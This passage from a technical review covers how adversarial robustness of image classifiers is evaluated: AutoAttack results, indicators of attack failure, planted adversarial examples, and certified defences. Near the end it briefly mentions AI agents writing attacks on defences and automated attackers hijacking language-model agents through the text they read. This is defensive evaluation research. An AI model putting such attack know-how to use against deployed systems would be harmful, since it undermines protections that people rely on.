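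The table shows accuracy in per cent for three CIFAR-10 defences, with ε at or very near 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wang and Zhang's network | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| k-Winner-Takes-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

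On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same accuracy. On k-Winner-Takes-All, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without any attack, while Square lowered it more than every gradient attack did.

Croce and Hein's 2020 study used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. Eight of the 49 deterministic models lost more than 30 points of accuracy. The DLR attack alone gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in 45 cases, and its figure was never more than 12 points above the lowest from the four attacks. With the cross-entropy attack, that gap once reached 89 points. In nine evaluations of randomised defences, for which AutoAttack averages each gradient over 20 draws, accuracy fell by between 6 and 38 points. AutoAttack failed to lower the reported accuracy of only one deterministic model, from Qin and colleagues,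 and its figure there was 0.03 points higher than theirs. They had used an attack with 200 steps and 180 restarts, so a long PGD-style attack can match AutoAttack on some models.

### AutoAttack today

AutoAttack is still the usual test. RobustBench uses it to rank defences, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the benchmark's standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks, which follow the advice of the 2019 checklist.

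Some papers run only part of AutoAttack. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, takes 40 steps instead of 100 and tests a quarter of the images. The paper discloses these changes and reports that its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

A more basic problem is that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) estimates this distance by comparing AutoAttack with a large pool of other attacks. It builds on AttackBench, a framework that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes as a way to test whether attacks are reliable. For each image, it records the smallest change with which any attack in the pool succeeds. These records give the lowest known curve of accuracy against ε for each model. An attack scores 100% if its curve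 matches the lowest one, and less if its curve is higher.

With a limit on each pixel value, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.9% on all 30 models. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the models to build a set of attacks, which at its largest budget matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the other 13. The differences were small, so AutoAttack is close to the best known result on these models. But all 30 models had some form of adversarial training, and the attacks in the pool are gradient-based, so the scores are weak evidence of how AutoAttack would do against an unusual design or masked gradients.

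Other attacks can also beat AutoAttack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey combined with a testing toolkit, cites one that did better on 16 of 20 defended models. That attack targets cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and pulls the search in a poor direction.

### Warning signs inside the attack

Instead of adding attacks, an evaluator can look for signs that the current one is malfunctioning. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turn six such signs into automatic measurements:

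1. The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
2. The loss changes by at least 10% on average at random points very close to the image.
3. The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a different image that the model classifies correctly.
4. The best loss was still improving by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps.
5. The adversarial example fools the substitute model on which the attacker made it, but not the defence.
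6. The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

Pintor and colleagues found the fault that the third sign indicates in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

The indicators would have revealed the problem with the diverse ensemble's evaluation, even though the ensemble passed the ordering test by 31 points. They flagged its developers' ten-step attack as unconverged on every image. They flagged no problems for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one with 48% accuracy, both of which Pintor and colleagues had evaluated properly.

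The indicators also detected failures of APGD. On k-Winner-Takes-All, the two versions of APGD left 35% and 28% accuracy, and the second indicator flagged a rough loss surface. A longer attack that averaged gradients over 2,000 nearby points left 9%. On a defence that can reject suspicious images, APGD left 20% accuracy with the DLR loss but only 2% with cross-entropy. This defence often gives all classes nearly equal scores, which makes the denominator of the DLR formula very small. It is worth running both losses because neither is reliable for every defence.

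The sixth indicator is harder to interpret. It also flagged all six of the recent robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested. On the five that came from RobustBench, the unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten images tested. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the published evaluations are unreliable. The attack does have a fault, since adversarial examples always exist when the perturbation has no limit. But a search that fails far from the original image may still work well within 8/255, and the high scores that Scionis and colleagues found for AutoAttack on similar models suggest that it often does.

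Pintor and colleagues warn against concluding too much when none of the indicators is triggered. They compare the indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Planting adversarial examples

Every check so far has the same difficulty: when an attack fails, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove it by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attack finds them. For each test image they:

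1. draw random points well inside the allowed region and others on its edge
2. pass all of these points through the defended network, stopping before its last layer
3. train a new last layer to answer 0 for the original image and the inner points, and 1 for the edge points
4. skip the image unless the new layer gets every point right
5. run the defence's original attack on the modified network.

Each edge point is now an adversarial example, because it lies within the limit and the network classifies it differently from the original image. The rest of the network is unchanged, so whatever hindered the attack before probably still does. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. It should also do much better than random sampling, or the test was too easy.

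Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it on 11. Two of those 11 defences had not yet been broken. On one of these two, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. This result led them to a bug in the evaluation code, which let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test perfectly and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

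Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the developers had set the attack to move away from the label the model predicted, not from the correct label, so on images the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random sampling found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, so passing meant little.

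A stronger attack had also broken each of the 13 defences, and nine of these 13 stronger attacks passed the test. Two of the 13 weak attacks passed, so a pass multiplies the odds that an attack is good enough by about 4.5. This number is only a rough guide, because the sample is small and Zimmermann and colleagues chose it. Even so, a pass is much better evidence about an attack than beating FGSM.

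Passing the test is still not sufficient, because real adversarial examples may be harder to reach than planted ones. It helps that the test's difficulty can be adjusted. On Mustafa and colleagues' network, the original PGD attack and APGD both did worse as Zimmermann and colleagues made the planted examples harder to reach, while FAB kept a perfect score. FAB also worked best against the real defence, reducing its accuracy to 0.71%.

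Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant examples during training for a different purpose. They take training images that seem close to a class boundary and replace the correct label with the most plausible wrong one. Once the network has learned the wrong label, they test whether a small change to the image makes it predict the correct one. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, this worked for 91.10% of the planted images, while an ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.82% of normal ones.

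Jung and Szyller are right that average figures hide a model's weakest cases. But they picked images near a boundary and trained the network to misclassify them, so it isn't surprising that the correct label is easy to restore. The gap does not show that the ordinary attack missed anything on normal images.

### Following the attack step by step

Another test studies the whole path of an attack instead of only its result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tries this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. It compares three versions of one small network and records 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 images for each version. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, with ε on the 0-to-1 scale.

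| Training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

According to the paper, the loss curves and gradient alignment of the two adversarially trained networks look alike despite their different robustness, and the number of steps before the model's first mistake distinguishes them much better.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks differ in robust accuracy by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are expected. The 60-point difference appears only at ε = 0.2. The networks also differed in gradient alignment. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The more robust network had the less consistent gradients, which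 does support the narrower point that smooth progress by an attack is not a measure of robustness.

Counting the steps to the first mistake records when an attack succeeded, so it can't reveal adversarial examples that the attack never found. Results from one small network on one simple dataset are also weak evidence for general advice.

### When the same method sometimes misleads

Adversarial training has the best record of any defence, but each network trained with one of its variants still needs its own test. TRADES, a popular variant, trains on unaltered images and adds a weighted penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on an image and on an adversarial version of it. When Croce and Hein tested one TRADES network in 2020, its accuracy under attack was 53.08%, only slightly below the reported 56.43%.

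*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that other TRADES networks can look considerably more robust than they are, though the problem is probabilistic and affects only some of them. The paper links the problem to TRADES's similarity to logit pairing, which researchers had abandoned because of gradient masking. According to Talluri, the risk depends on β, the learning rate and the batch size. A sound result for one TRADES network therefore does not guarantee that the result for another will be sound.

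Talluri's toolkit screens for masking with a measure called the first-order stationary condition. It estimates how much further an attack could still raise the loss:

c = ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) − (g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ)

Here δᵢ is the change the attack has made to pixel value i, and gᵢ is the gradient entry at the attacked image. The first term is the largest gain possible under the gradient, and the second is the part of that gain the attack has already achieved. A value of c well above zero after many steps means the attack has not converged. But c is also zero when the gradient is zero, so a low value can come from an attack that has converged or from one that had no gradient to follow.

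### Can a program find the right attack?

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because even papers that tried to follow the 2019 checklist had produced faulty evaluations. They thought the field lacked a procedure that works reliably without tuning for each defence. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They had broken thirteen defences, and some of their strategies worked on more than one, but no single strategy would have been enough for all of them.

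Both sides accept that low accuracy under AutoAttack proves a defence weak, and Croce and Hein call their program a minimum test, not the ultimate attack. This leaves open how strongly high accuracy supports a claim of robustness. An evaluation of JPEG compression by Pintor and colleagues supports the sceptics. APGD can't attack a step that has no derivative, so they made the adversarial examples on the undefended network. The defence kept 51% accuracy against one version of APGD and 70% against the other. When they replaced the missing derivative with an approximation, accuracy fell to about 1%.

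The best argument for a fixed program such as AutoAttack is that developers who write their own adaptive attack have little reason to keep improving it once it fails to break their defence. They can't quietly weaken AutoAttack, and everyone's results are comparable. A sensible evaluation therefore needs both AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, and a high AutoAttack score on an unusual defence should count for less than the same score on an adversarially trained network.

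AI agents have since made a new kind of automated attack possible, because an agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions intended as exercises. An agent breaks a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half of its original value. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%.

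In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues traced where the agents got stuck. They had each agent first build a working FGSM attack, to confirm that the gradient was useful, and then extend it to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run, obtained gradients for 22, and built a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Many other failures were ordinary software problems, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one programming library.

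In 2025, agents could automate the routine part of the work but struggled with the part that Tramèr and colleagues had said needs judgement. Far more capable models have appeared since, so those success rates are out of date. In work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) used an AI agent to develop new attack algorithms, and argues that no defence has a credible claim to robustness unless it survives attacks of this kind. *AutoDojo* (2026) used an automated attacker that adapts its attempts to hijack AI agents through the text they read, and found that the most robust defences were built into the system around the model. However good such attackers become, their attacks can only give an upper bound on a defence's robust accuracy.

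### What a certificate settles

Only a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For a linear classifier, the proof is a short calculation. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds the other class's by 3x₁ − 2x₂, and an input has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2. The difference is 1.1. If an attack can change each input value by at most ε = 0.1, it can lower the difference by at most 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. The difference is therefore always at least 0.6, so no attack within this limit can change the classifier's answer for this input.

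For a deep network, a verifier can do something similar layer by layer, using a method called interval bound propagation. It calculates the lowest and highest values each unit could take and passes these ranges to the next layer. The ranges grow too wide because the calculation assumes that all units can take their worst values at once, even if no single image could cause that. A verifier can therefore fail to certify an image on which the network is robust.

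Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the proof succeeds. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be lower than this. When the two figures are very close, as they were for the certified MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested, no future attack can lower the measured accuracy much, so it no longer matters whether PGD beat FGSM.

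Provable defences are limited in accuracy and scale. Developers have to train the network so that the ranges stay narrow, which restricts what it can learn. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that these defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large ε, and Zimmermann and colleagues said much the same in 2022. The 2026 distillation paper uses networks of only seven layers, in line with other recent work on this kind of training. Its limit for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, is just 1/255.

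Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, the answer can't change within the radius

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. The guarantee is statistical, because the verifier estimates p from a sample.

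This radius limits the straight-line distance between two images, not the change to each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 moves the image 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. A certificate must reach that far to cover every change FGSM and PGD may make at ε = 8/255. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images and 44.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75, but at most 12.5% at a radius of 2. For ImageNet images of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the distance at ε = 4/255 is about 6.1. The largest radius the paper reports for ImageNet is 2, where certified accuracy is 24.8%.

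Computing time is another drawback. The leading certificates on ImageNet use diffusion models to remove the added noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster but does not match their certified accuracy.

A third approach limits how quickly a network's scores can change. If the gap between two scores can shrink by at most K for each unit the input moves, a lead of m cannot be overturned within a distance of m/K. LipNeXt, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites, extends this kind of certificate to models with billions of parameters, so size alone no longer rules certificates out.

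A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model, so one for small pixel changes does not cover rotated images. It also applies to only one trained network, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that the amount of certified robustness can vary greatly with the random seed used in training. A proof can also be wrong if the program that produces it has a bug. Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.
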